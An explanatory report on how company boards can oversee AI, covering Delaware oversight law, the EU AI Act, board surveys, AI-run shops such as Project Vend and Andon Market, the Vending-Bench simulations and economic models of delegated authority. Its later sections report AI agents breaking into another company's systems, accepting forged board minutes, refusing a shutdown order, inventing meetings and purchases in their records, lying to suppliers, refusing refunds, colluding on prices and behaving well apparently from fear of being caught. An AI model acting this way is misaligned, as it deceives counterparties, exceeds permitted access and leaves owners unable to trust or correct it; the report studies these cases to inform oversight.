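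The gap may come from discrimination by race or sex, which American law forbids in lending, or from differences in income or debts between the groups. It is a good reason to compare applicants with similar finances, and a board can ask for that comparison without knowing how the software works.

*Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a 2026 CLS Blue Sky Blog post by four specialists in boards and AI, recommends quarterly reports on approved uses of AI, overrides and incidents, as well as rules for which problems must go to the board. For automated lending and pricing, useful reports might include the following.

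| Report to the board | Possible warning at a lender | Possible warning at a firm with automated prices |
|---|---|---|
| Results for separate groups or markets | Similar applicants get different answers | Margins rise only where competitors use the same software |
| Overrides | Staff approve every refusal within seconds | Managers raise most of the software's prices |
| Changes to the system | An update took effect without independent testing | Someone loosened a limit and nobody reviewed it |
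| Complaints and legal advice | A regulator asks the lender to explain its refusals | Customers sue the software's supplier for price-fixing |
| Incidents | A fault lasted for months before staff noticed it | Staff could not find anyone with permission to stop the system |

The override figures are useful only if the people reviewing the software's decisions have a real chance to disagree. California's new rules on automated decisions include a sensible test, which Akin summarises. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision, so the pricing manager who approves 10,000 prices an hour would not count.

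Most of the warnings in the table would not be enough to make directors liable. Shareholders would have to show that a warning reached the directors, that it pointed to serious wrongdoing, and that the directors knowingly failed to respond. A regulator's letter about unlawful refusals is much harder to ignore in good faith than a slightly unusual override rate, which is a reason to ask a question.

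Some of the earlier cases show how much directors' liability depends on who received the warning. Knight Capital's 97 automated emails went to staff, so its directors could not have consciously ignored them. AXA Rosenberg's founder gave a director a false answer about errors in the model, and without other evidence the director could hardly be blamed for believing it. But the boards of large landlords had a public warning about RealPage from October 2022, when ProPublica published its investigation and renters began to sue. If any of those landlords kept using the software without checking whose data it relied on, its directors would find that harder to justify for the years after 2022 than for the years before.

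### No known ruling on AI

As of late 2026, no Delaware court appears to have decided an oversight claim about AI. Akin's guide illustrates the risk with an unnamed company whose chief executive repeated an AI tool's mistake about climate disclosures, but cites no judgment on such a claim.

In an AI case, the difference between breaking the law and losing money would matter. Allen wrote that a reporting system should cover both legal compliance and business performance, but the potential liability he described for directors was for losses caused by breaking the law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market. The judge held that failing to recognise the extent of a business risk is different from failing to stop fraud or other illegal conduct.

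The court took a similar view of cybersecurity in 2022. Hackers had used software made by SolarWinds to break into its customers' systems, and shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack was discovered. The judge considered the board's reporting poor but found no bad faith, and the shareholders had not alleged that the company broke a cybersecurity law.

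Zillow's directors would therefore probably have a strong defence to an oversight claim, because paying too much for houses is legal. Directors would have a weaker defence if their firm's pricing software helped fix prices unlawfully, or if their trading firm lacked controls required by law. Directors may face less risk of liability for a legal pricing system that bankrupts the firm than for an illegal one that makes a profit.

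### Can the duty reach systems that nobody understands?

Many lawyers and advisers think the existing duty is sufficient. It does not require a lender's directors to be programmers, just as it did not require Blue Bell's directors to be microbiologists. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post argues that supervising AI involves established responsibilities under new conditions. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a different duty in common-law countries, the duty to act in the company's best interests, is flexible enough to deal with AI, but it admits that this duty is rarely enforced.

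Akin is less comfortable because AI has no equivalent of the stock exchange rules for setting up an audit committee. Directors who follow those rules can be fairly confident that they have done the minimum. Akin also advises that scattered controls run by individual departments are not enough, and that a board needs a view of AI across the whole company. This advice is sensible but goes beyond what Allen required. He left the level of detail to the directors, and ignoring a law firm's recommendations is not in itself bad faith.

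Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act Age* that courts defer to directors because directors have exercised their own judgment, even if they judged badly. If a board relies on an opaque system that it cannot question, a court that defers to the board may be protecting "abdication". The two authors would keep deference where software informs human judgment, but doubt that it is justified where software replaces that judgment. They do not propose new duties.

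Their argument applies best to decisions that directors are supposed to make themselves, such as whether to buy another company. Boards have never set individual prices or approved ordinary loans. When software makes those decisions, a board can supervise the results without understanding the software, just as it supervises a sales force without listening to every call. Boeing's engineers understood MCAS well enough to identify its main weakness, so the Boeing case does not show that opacity defeats oversight.

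A board cannot always judge a system by its results alone, however. AXA Rosenberg's clients could not detect the error from their returns because luck affected those returns too much, and a landlord cannot observe what rents would have been if its competitors had used different software. In such cases a board needs independent tests, such as running the system on past decisions with one fact changed. These tests are still possible when a system is opaque, and they matter more. The harder problem for shareholders is that a board can carelessly skip the tests and still escape liability.

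### How the EU AI Act could raise the standard

Montagnani and Passador argue that the EU AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, will affect what people expect of directors even though it does not regulate company boards. The Act requires companies to manage risks, keep records and arrange human supervision for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. Once a company has to produce this information, its directors will find it harder to claim they could not have obtained it.

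The EU AI Act could also matter in Delaware because it applies to foreign companies whose systems affect the EU market. A Delaware lender that uses a high-risk system in Europe without the required supervision violates the Act. Shareholders could then present the failure as a compliance problem, which Delaware courts treat more seriously than a business risk. An ordinary retailer's pricing software would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so the Act would affect the retailer's directors less.

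This remains a prediction because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post also overstates the law in saying that directors face personal liability under the Act if oversight is lacking. The Act imposes obligations on companies that supply or use AI systems, so a claim against a director would normally have to rest on another law.

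More paperwork may not improve supervision. Montagnani and Passador borrow the sociologist Michael Power's phrase "rituals of verification" for checks that satisfy an auditor without revealing much about the system. For example, a lender could record that a person reviewed every refusal, even if she spent only two seconds on each. Under Delaware's test, such records might even protect the directors, who could point to a reporting system they believed was working.

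### What surveys of boards measure

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that companies have been quicker to disclose AI risks than to organise their boards to oversee them. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post collects several of the figures but omits the sample sizes and exact questions, and some of its authors advise boards for a living, so the figures are a rough guide.

The largest change is in disclosure. The Conference Board found that the share of large American public companies reporting AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. Companies have an obvious reason to report the risk, because investors then find it harder to claim that the company hid it. But a lawyer can draft the warning without the board learning anything about the company's systems.

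Investors may soon get more useful information. In December 2025 an SEC advisory committee recommended that companies disclose how they define AI, how their boards oversee it and, if it is material, how they use it. Glass Lewis, the proxy adviser, asks for similar disclosures in its 2026 guidelines, but neither recommendation is binding.

Committee charters, which set out what each board committee must do, have changed much less. The National Association of Corporate Directors reported in 2025 that 27% of boards had added AI to a charter. Adding AI to a charter makes particular directors responsible for it, whereas nobody on Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. But it does not show whether those directors receive useful reports. A 2026 survey by Protiviti, a consultancy, and BoardProspects, a recruitment network for directors, found that 26% of boards discuss AI at every meeting.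 The frequency of discussion is also an imperfect measure, because two thorough reviews a year may be more useful than seven short updates.

Competence is the hardest to measure, and the surveys rely on directors' opinions of themselves. EY found in 2025 that two-thirds of directors thought their boards knew too little about AI. The Conference Board reported in 2026 that 23% of directors called themselves fluent in it. Those directors are probably concentrated in technology companies, so the share of ten-person boards with at least one is probably lower than the roughly 93% expected if they were spread randomly. A director who is fluent in using a chatbot also may not know how to test a credit model.

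A&O Shearman's *The Board’s Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) cites a KPMG survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries about their organisations' use of AI. Only 11% were getting measurable results at scale, and over 80% of that group said they had proper governance, including board attention. This does not show that governance caused the success, because organisations that make money from AI have more reason to bring it to the board and may also describe their own controls generously.

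### Could AI close the information gap?

Directors may use AI to learn more about their companies. Jørgensen (2026) argues in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that the technology gives them analytical abilities that only managers used to have. Investors, regulators and courts might then expect more of directors and judge them partly by what they could have discovered. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards.

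The argument is plausible where directors can examine the company's data directly. A director with access to the lender's loan decisions could ask an AI tool to compare approval rates before and after each update and find the change hidden by the 62% total. If she has only management's two-page summary, the tool cannot recover what the summary left out. Managers can also use AI to prepare more persuasive papers, so the gap may not narrow even if directors learn more.

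Constant monitoring would create another difficulty. Suppose a tool tracks 1,000 measures for a board, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week. The directors would receive about 130 false alarms a quarter. If a real warning arrived among them, shareholders might later say that the board had known about the problem, although no director had noticed the warning. A board that wants such monitoring needs someone to investigate the alarms, and it needs clear rules about which ones it will see.

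Delaware's test also limits how far AI can raise the legal standard. A director who fails to use a helpful tool may be careless, but she acts in bad faith only if she knows she is failing in her duty. Courts could expect more in countries where directors are more often liable for carelessness. Kourabas and Tsang, who use Australian law as their example, warn that some of AI's efficiencies may conflict with the rules that hold directors accountable. They recommend choosing the right people to supervise decisions that involve AI and giving boards guidance on how to make those decisions.

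### When OpenAI knew

A board cannot act on a warning that nobody in the company has noticed. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. OpenAI also did not learn until August that an Australian government portal had been accessed in June.

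These dates do not show that OpenAI's directors breached their duty, and directors who did not know of an intrusion could not have consciously ignored it. But the delay raises the question of whether the company had a system capable of informing them. An AI agent may do harm on someone else's computers, where its owner's sales figures, customer complaints and internal alarms will not reveal it. A&O Shearman advises boards that such incidents justify significant investment in controls. A board could usefully measure how long staff take to discover that an agent has exceeded its permitted limits, and how often an outsider discovers it first.

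On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord could still affect what directors know. An auditor who reports to a committee gives the board a source of information outside management, and directors would find it difficult to ignore a serious finding in good faith. If the committee acted on the report, shareholders of a Delaware company could ask to inspect it. The accord's effect depends largely on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may examine, and whether directors receive the report before managers can edit it.

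## Shops run by AI agents: Project Vend, Andon Market and Vending-Bench

In a few very small businesses, an AI agent chooses the stock, sets the prices and answers the customers, replacing the managers a board could usually ask about the company's software. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how AI agents behave in business, set up the best-known of these businesses, several of them with Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models.

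### A shop in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) quotes the instructions, which began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and told the model to make a profit.

Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on the office's messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge when Claudius asked for help and also acted as its wholesaler without telling it. Claudius's instructions described it as an owner, but it had no legal right to the goods or the money.

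The shop lost money. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which started a craze for metal cubes. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large number of these cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. Anthropic also reports that a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

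Employees also talked Claudius into discounts, including 25% off for Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate made up 99% of the customers. If a drink cost the shop $2 and sold for $2.50, customers with the discount would pay less than $1.88, and the shop would lose about 12 cents on nearly every sale. When the employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

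On 31 March Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal later that day, after recording a meeting with Anthropic's security staff in its notes that never took place. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. The episode is worrying for an owner because an AI agent's notes are one of the main records the owner would use to check its work.

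Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but expected better tools and models to fix most of the mistakes. It also pointed out that even imperfect AI managers would be worth using if they matched people's performance at a lower cost.

### An AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second attempt with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and take customers' payments before ordering. It still had to go through a person to buy anything.

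Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius reported to it in a chat channel. In one message, Cash required Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and banned prices with a margin below 50%. Cash could approve or refuse requests itself, whereas SKAI gives opinions to a board of human directors.

After Cash arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop more than discounts do, so an owner who tracked only discounts would have overestimated Cash's success. If the shop buys an item for $6 and sells it for $10, a 20% discount cuts the profit from $4 to $2. A full refund to a customer who keeps the item turns the profit into a $6 loss, which takes three discounted sales to recover.

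Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. Some of those customers may have deserved a refund, so these counts alone don't prove that Cash was too lenient. Still, Anthropic thought the shop might have started making money in spite of Cash, its chief executive. The company sometimes found in the morning that Cash and Claudius had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

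Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. An employee once proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for onions in January. Both systems were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

A supervisor built on the same model as the shopkeeper may miss the same problems. Suppose the shopkeeper fails to see what is wrong with 100 money-losing deals and proposes them. A supervisor that catches 90% of bad deals chosen at random would let 10 of these through if it caught them at the same rate, but if it shares the shopkeeper's model, it might let through, say, 80. To find out how much protection a supervisor adds, an owner has to test it on the shopkeeper's own mistakes.

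Fixed procedures helped more. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic. A procedure like this applies to every request, even those that look fine to the model, whereas a supervisor can object only to problems it notices. Dividing the work also seems to have helped. A separate AI agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom clothing and other branded goods, many at a decent profit, while Claudius concentrated on food and drink.

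By the end, the shop had few loss-making weeks and had opened in New York and London. But over the same period, Anthropic had changed the models, tools, instructions and management, and its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Anthropic also had no comparable shop without a chief executive. Its ranking of what worked therefore rests on informed judgment rather than measurement.

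### Forged instructions from a board

In November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try the shop for three weeks. The Journal's account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, describes nearly 70 journalists negotiating with Claudius. The first version of Claudius gave away almost everything it had, including a PlayStation 5, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

The second version used a newer model and put Seymour Cash in charge, and at first it refused to cut prices. Then a reporter presented forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's powers and stopped the shop from selling for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who eventually accepted it, and the shop went back to giving everything away.

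A human chief executive would know the directors, could telephone the chair to check the minutes, and would wonder why nobody had told her about the meeting. The two AI agents apparently judged the documents by their content and how official they looked, both of which a forger controls.

Making the agents more suspicious would help them resist impostors, but it could also lead them to wrongly refuse their real owners. If Cash had rejected every document that limited its powers, a genuine board could not have suspended it.

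Companies normally deal with this outside the conversation. A bank, for example, takes payment instructions from people the company has named in advance and doesn't rely on the wording of a letter to identify them. The owner of an AI-run shop could similarly keep the chief executive's powers in settings that only a few named people can change. The AI agents then wouldn't have to decide whether a document is genuine, because no document could change their powers.

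The overseers of Project Vend had to use this kind of outside control in Anthropic's office. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how a group of employees had voted and announced that one of them was now the real chief executive. The overseers gave the job back to Cash, the AI.

Vendo, a later AI agent from Andon Labs, did better against a forgery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to mislead it. Vendo rejected a fake letter on hotel notepaper that used the names of senior staff. But the journalists also asked for items such as firearms and marijuana, so Vendo may have objected to the goods instead of recognising the forgery.

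Vendo also refused when a journalist told it to shut down and hand control to a person. The refusal was reasonable if the journalist had no authority over Vendo, but it would be alarming if the order came from the owner.

### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a much larger shop, Andon Market, in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. It sells books, candles, prints and games. An AI agent called Luna manages it, using email, a phone line, security cameras and a company card. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive.

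Andon Labs kept the legal rights and duties of a business owner, although Andon Market's website described the shop as "AI-owned" and carried a message signed "Luna, Owner".

| Matter | What Luna did | What stayed with Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the shop and hired painters | Signed the three-year lease and obtained permits |
| Money | Chose what to buy and set prices | Supplied $100,000 and the card |
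| Staff | Interviewed and selected workers, and set their shifts | Employs them and guarantees their pay |
| Dismissal | Recommended it | Prompted, reviewed and carried it out |

Early on, Luna made ordinary mistakes, ordering too many kinds of scented candle and scheduling too few people for busy weekend hours. It also did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

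The first dismissal, in August 2026, is the best evidence of how much Luna managed by itself. A worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, so it kept issuing warnings and arranging training. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

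Andon Labs had the right to dismiss the worker, and in practice it also made the decision when the question came up. Petersson had told a business conference in June that the company's shops had no human decision-makers, which is hard to reconcile with this episode.

In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without people, and asked "the Board" when it was stuck. It was replying to someone who had asked for logs separating the AI's decisions from people's. Such logs would be better evidence than the post, because Luna may not remember its decisions accurately and the company behind it benefits if people believe it has built an independent manager.

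Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview in which a clerk said he felt as though he ran the shop himself alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster in photos of the floor and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a "decent manager" that is flexible about time off. Luna has authority over his tasks, but he can see the shop much better than it can, so in practice he decides which instructions to follow.

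### What the shop has earned

Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop had made no profit by August. In September, the local news site SFGate reported that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, as quoted by Slashdot.

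Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. The rent is $7,500 a month, or about $247 a day. The shop advertised that it was open 56 hours a week, so one clerk at $20 an hour would cost an average of $160 a day. If goods cost half of their selling price, the shop needs sales of more than $800 a day to cover the rent and one clerk. The $500 estimate looks too low, unless it refers to profit on the goods sold or leaves out costs that Andon Labs pays.

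The shop's balance probably excludes some costs. It fell by $40,000 in about five months, or $8,000 a month, which is only slightly more than the rent. But revenue did not cover the cost of the AI model, and the shop also started with two full-time workers. Screens in the shop show its sales to the dollar, which is far more detail than most shareholders get, but an owner also needs to know which costs the manager's results include.

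Andon Labs may not mind the shop's losses as much as an ordinary retailer's shareholders would, because it also gains publicity and research from the shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to promote the start-up. That is a little harsh, since the shop has produced useful evidence about what an AI manager gets wrong.

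### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an AI agent called Mona. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. According to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the baristas put Mona's oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

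The café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, which is reassuring about how it treats its staff, but such inspectors do not assess whether a manager buys sensibly. Petersson told the conference that AI agents do best in simple operations like vending machines, and that cafés and shops are messier because they involve contractors, staff and regulators.

### Vending-Bench: a simulated year

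Testing models in real shops is slow and expensive, and no two models face the same customers, so Andon Labs built a simulation. In the first version, which its founders described in February 2025, a model started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate one vending machine. It found suppliers, ordered by email, set prices and had the machine restocked. Its score was its net worth at the end, including cash and unsold stock.

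In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it made no sales and finished with $476. In another bad run, it mistakenly thought a delivery had arrived and could not stock the machine. It declared the business closed, then tried to report the $2 fee it was still being charged to the FBI.

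All the models had runs that went wrong like this. The failures had no clear connection with when a model's working memory filled up. That is some evidence against Anthropic and Andon Labs' suggested explanation for the newsroom trial, that Claudius had too much conversation to keep track of. But the newsroom used different models, and its customers were trying to confuse them.

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a full simulated year. The model again starts with $500 and is told to maximise its bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the average final balance over five runs, and this version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In a separate competition, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. Balances from the two tests are not comparable, because a model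 in the Arena shares its customers with the others.

### Profit and conduct

The balance does not show how a model earned its money. A model that refuses a justified $3 refund ends with $3 more. A real shop might lose the customer or face a complaint, but consequences that would come after the simulated year do not affect the model's balance. The instruction to maximise the balance therefore rewards some conduct that a sensible owner would forbid.

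Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in Vending-Bench 2 in February 2026, according to Futurism, but Andon Labs found that it behaved deceptively. In April, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that cites Andon Labs' results. GPT-5.5 used honest tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman had a reason to publicise this, but the result matters because it suggests that a model does not need to deceive to do well.

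Andon Labs' May 2026 post *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* rated Opus 4.8 as better behaved than several earlier Claude models but much worse at running the business than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It also described Opus 4.8 as "scared of getting caught". If that fear explains the model's good behaviour, an owner could not count on the same behaviour when the model expects nobody to look.

In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. Andon Labs thinks models find ways to justify bad behaviour to themselves. If so, an owner who reads only a model's explanation of a decision may find nothing wrong with the decision.

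Press reports have confused the July results. Playing alone, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,181.87, the highest on the leaderboard. In the Arena round of 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the solo average, rounded to $11,182, as the competition result, which wrongly makes Opus 5 the winner.

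During that round the models agreed on prices and then broke their agreements. All three paid $1.50 for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent profit per bottle to become the cheapest seller. Performance Golf's *AI Models Exhibit Ruthless Behavior in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), a machine-written summary, also describes collusion and price manipulation by Opus 5.

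Customers pay less when a company breaks a price truce. But a real company could face an antitrust case for making the agreement, even if it cheated afterwards. Days before the results came out, Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be accurate, since a model may be honest with its user and still deceive its competitors. A company that buys such a model would need to test it in the kind of market where it will operate.

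### A simple rule that beat four models

A profitable AI agent may still be worse than ordinary software. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing five language models with a fixed set of rules. Each managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Stock took three days to arrive, and every visit to a machine cost 35 yuan.

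The rules mainly decide how much stock to hold. They estimate demand from the last 30 days of sales and then balance the profit lost when a product runs out against the cost of having too much:

target = profit lost per missed sale ÷ (profit lost per missed sale + cost per leftover unit)

If a drink earns 2 yuan and a leftover bottle costs 0.1 yuan in storage and waste, the machine should hold enough to meet demand about 95% of the time (2 ÷ 2.1). The rules also call for restocking every machine weekly and testing small price changes. Economists worked out the basic formula in the 1950s.

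| Manager | Final net assets (yuan) | Stock wasted | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Fixed rules | 210,970 | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 0.60% | 42% |

All five models made money in every run, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rules. An owner who saw only the other four's profits might have been satisfied. Looking only at waste could also mislead her. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, largely because it held so little, and its shelves were completely empty on a quarter of machine-days.

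Some of the mistakes resembled Luna's forgotten policy. GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests to send out more units of a product than the warehouse held, corrected itself, and made the same four requests five days later. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse and had sold none for weeks. A check in the ordering software could have stopped both mistakes.

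GPT-6.1 Sol finished about 98,000 yuan ahead of the rules and cost only around $240 per 180-day run, which is a good reason not to dismiss AI managers. But Shi and colleagues tested each model only three times, in one simulated world. They built it from the sales records of real vending machines, which makes it more realistic than most, but they had to assume how customers respond to prices. The results also do not show how a model would treat a customer or a supplier, because neither can negotiate with it in the simulation.

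### From one shop to a company with shareholders

The real trials have been tiny. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Trials this small can reveal that a particular failure is possible but cannot measure how often it happens, which matters more to a large company.

If an AI manager makes a disastrous mistake on average once per 100 months of running a shop, a five-month trial of one shop has about a 5% chance of revealing the problem. A chain of 2,000 shops would have about 20 such mistakes a month. If all the shops ran on the same model, many of the mistakes could happen at the same time, for instance after an update or when customers shared a trick that worked.

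The trials also had unusually attentive owners. Anthropic and Andon Labs could read their AI agents' messages and step in when something went wrong. If reading one shop's messages takes an hour a day, the chain would need 250 people working eight-hour days to read them all. It would probably check a sample instead, or have another AI agent read them, which would have the same weakness as Seymour Cash. The chain's directors would see a summary and its shareholders quarterly results.

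No outside shareholders relied on these shops for a return, and the only board that tried to remove an AI chief executive was fake. The trials therefore give no direct evidence of whether real directors could supervise an AI manager on shareholders' behalf. They do suggest some questions to settle first, such as who can change the manager's powers and whether its records match the stock and the bank account. In the Fortune test, Vendo recorded purchases it had not made.

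More evidence may come from Pion, a platform Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that lets AI agents run a business with access to its email, phone and bank account. It is a research preview with a waiting list. Businesses that volunteer will probably be simpler or more adventurous than average, and Andon Labs now has a commercial interest in the results it reports.

Petersson recommends that large companies first build a "shadow copy", in which an AI agent makes every decision on paper while people continue to run the business. This is a cheap and sensible test, because the directors can compare the two sets of decisions without risking money. But customers and suppliers would respond to the human managers' decisions, so the test could not show how they would react to the AI agent's prices, or how hard they would try to cheat it once it could spend the company's money.

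## Does automation move control away from owners? The economic arguments

The owners of the AI-run shops wanted to learn from them, so they watched closely. Most owners have less time, and economists have studied when a busy owner will check a subordinate's decision and when she will approve it unchecked. Their models suggest that she will usually check less as automated systems improve, and that she will often be better off. Some AI researchers worry that owners could keep checking less until they can no longer direct their own companies.

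### Why a sensible owner checks less

In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, an owner and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the owner finds out, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends the one he likes best, and she approves it because picking a project blindly would probably be worse. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

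The two economists had people in mind, but software can take the subordinate's place. The model then needs three numbers:

- E is the probability that the owner works out the best choice herself. This costs her E²/2 in time and effort, so each further improvement costs more than the last.
- e is the probability that the system finds a worthwhile choice.
- a is what the owner gets from the system's choice, on a scale where her best possible payoff is 1.

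Her expected payoff is

payoff = E + (1 − E) × e × a − E²/2

The first term covers the cases where she knows the best choice, and the second covers those where she relies on the system. If she checks a little more, she gains the difference between the best payoff and what she could expect from the system, which is 1 − ae. The extra effort costs her E. She does best by stopping where the two are equal:

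E = 1 − ae

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system's choices give the owner 90% of the best payoff (a = 0.9), and that a better system then replaces it.

| | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| System finds a worthwhile choice (e) | 50% | 95% |
| Owner works out the best choice herself (E) | 55% | 14.5% |
| System in effect decides, (1 − E) × e | about 23% | about 81% |
| Owner's payoff | about 0.60 | about 0.87 |

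The owner can still reject any decision, but the system now makes about four in five of them. She has gained by giving up most of her real authority, so automation has not necessarily harmed owners when people review fewer decisions.

In Aghion and Tirole's own version, the subordinate also chooses how hard to work, and he works less when his superior intervenes more, because she may overrule whatever he finds. A superior can therefore sometimes gain from being too busy to interfere. The illustration keeps e fixed because software does not work less hard when someone overrules it, but the people who configure the software may.

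### Small shareholders were hardly checking anyway

The owner in the illustration receives the whole benefit of her checking, but Aghion and Tirole point out that owners intervene less when they have to share that benefit. A shareholder with 1% of a company who pays for her own research gains only 1% of its value, so she chooses E = 0.01 × (1 − ae). That is 0.55% with the weaker system and 0.145% with the better one, which in practice means she checks nothing in either case.

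Automation mostly takes decisions from managers, who already had most of the real authority, and takes little from small shareholders, who were not using their control. Whether shareholders gain or lose depends partly on whether the software's choices suit them better than the managers' did. For example, a manager who likes running a large business may buy too many houses, which software with a sensible target might avoid. But if the managers set the target, the software may carry out their preferences more thoroughly than their staff did.

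### When the owner trusts the system too much

The owner needs to know how good the system's choices are for her, but she may misjudge this. Suppose she still believes that a is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. With the better system, she works out the best choice only 14.5% of the time, and her payoff is about 0.54. If she knew the true value, she would work out the best choice 52.5% of the time, and her payoff would be about 0.61.

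This mistake leaves her about 0.07 worse off. With the weaker system, the same false belief would leave her only 0.02 worse off, because she would still work out more than half of the decisions herself. Misplaced trust therefore does more harm when the system finds something to recommend more often. If the true value of a were below 0.45, the owner would do worse with the better system than with no system.

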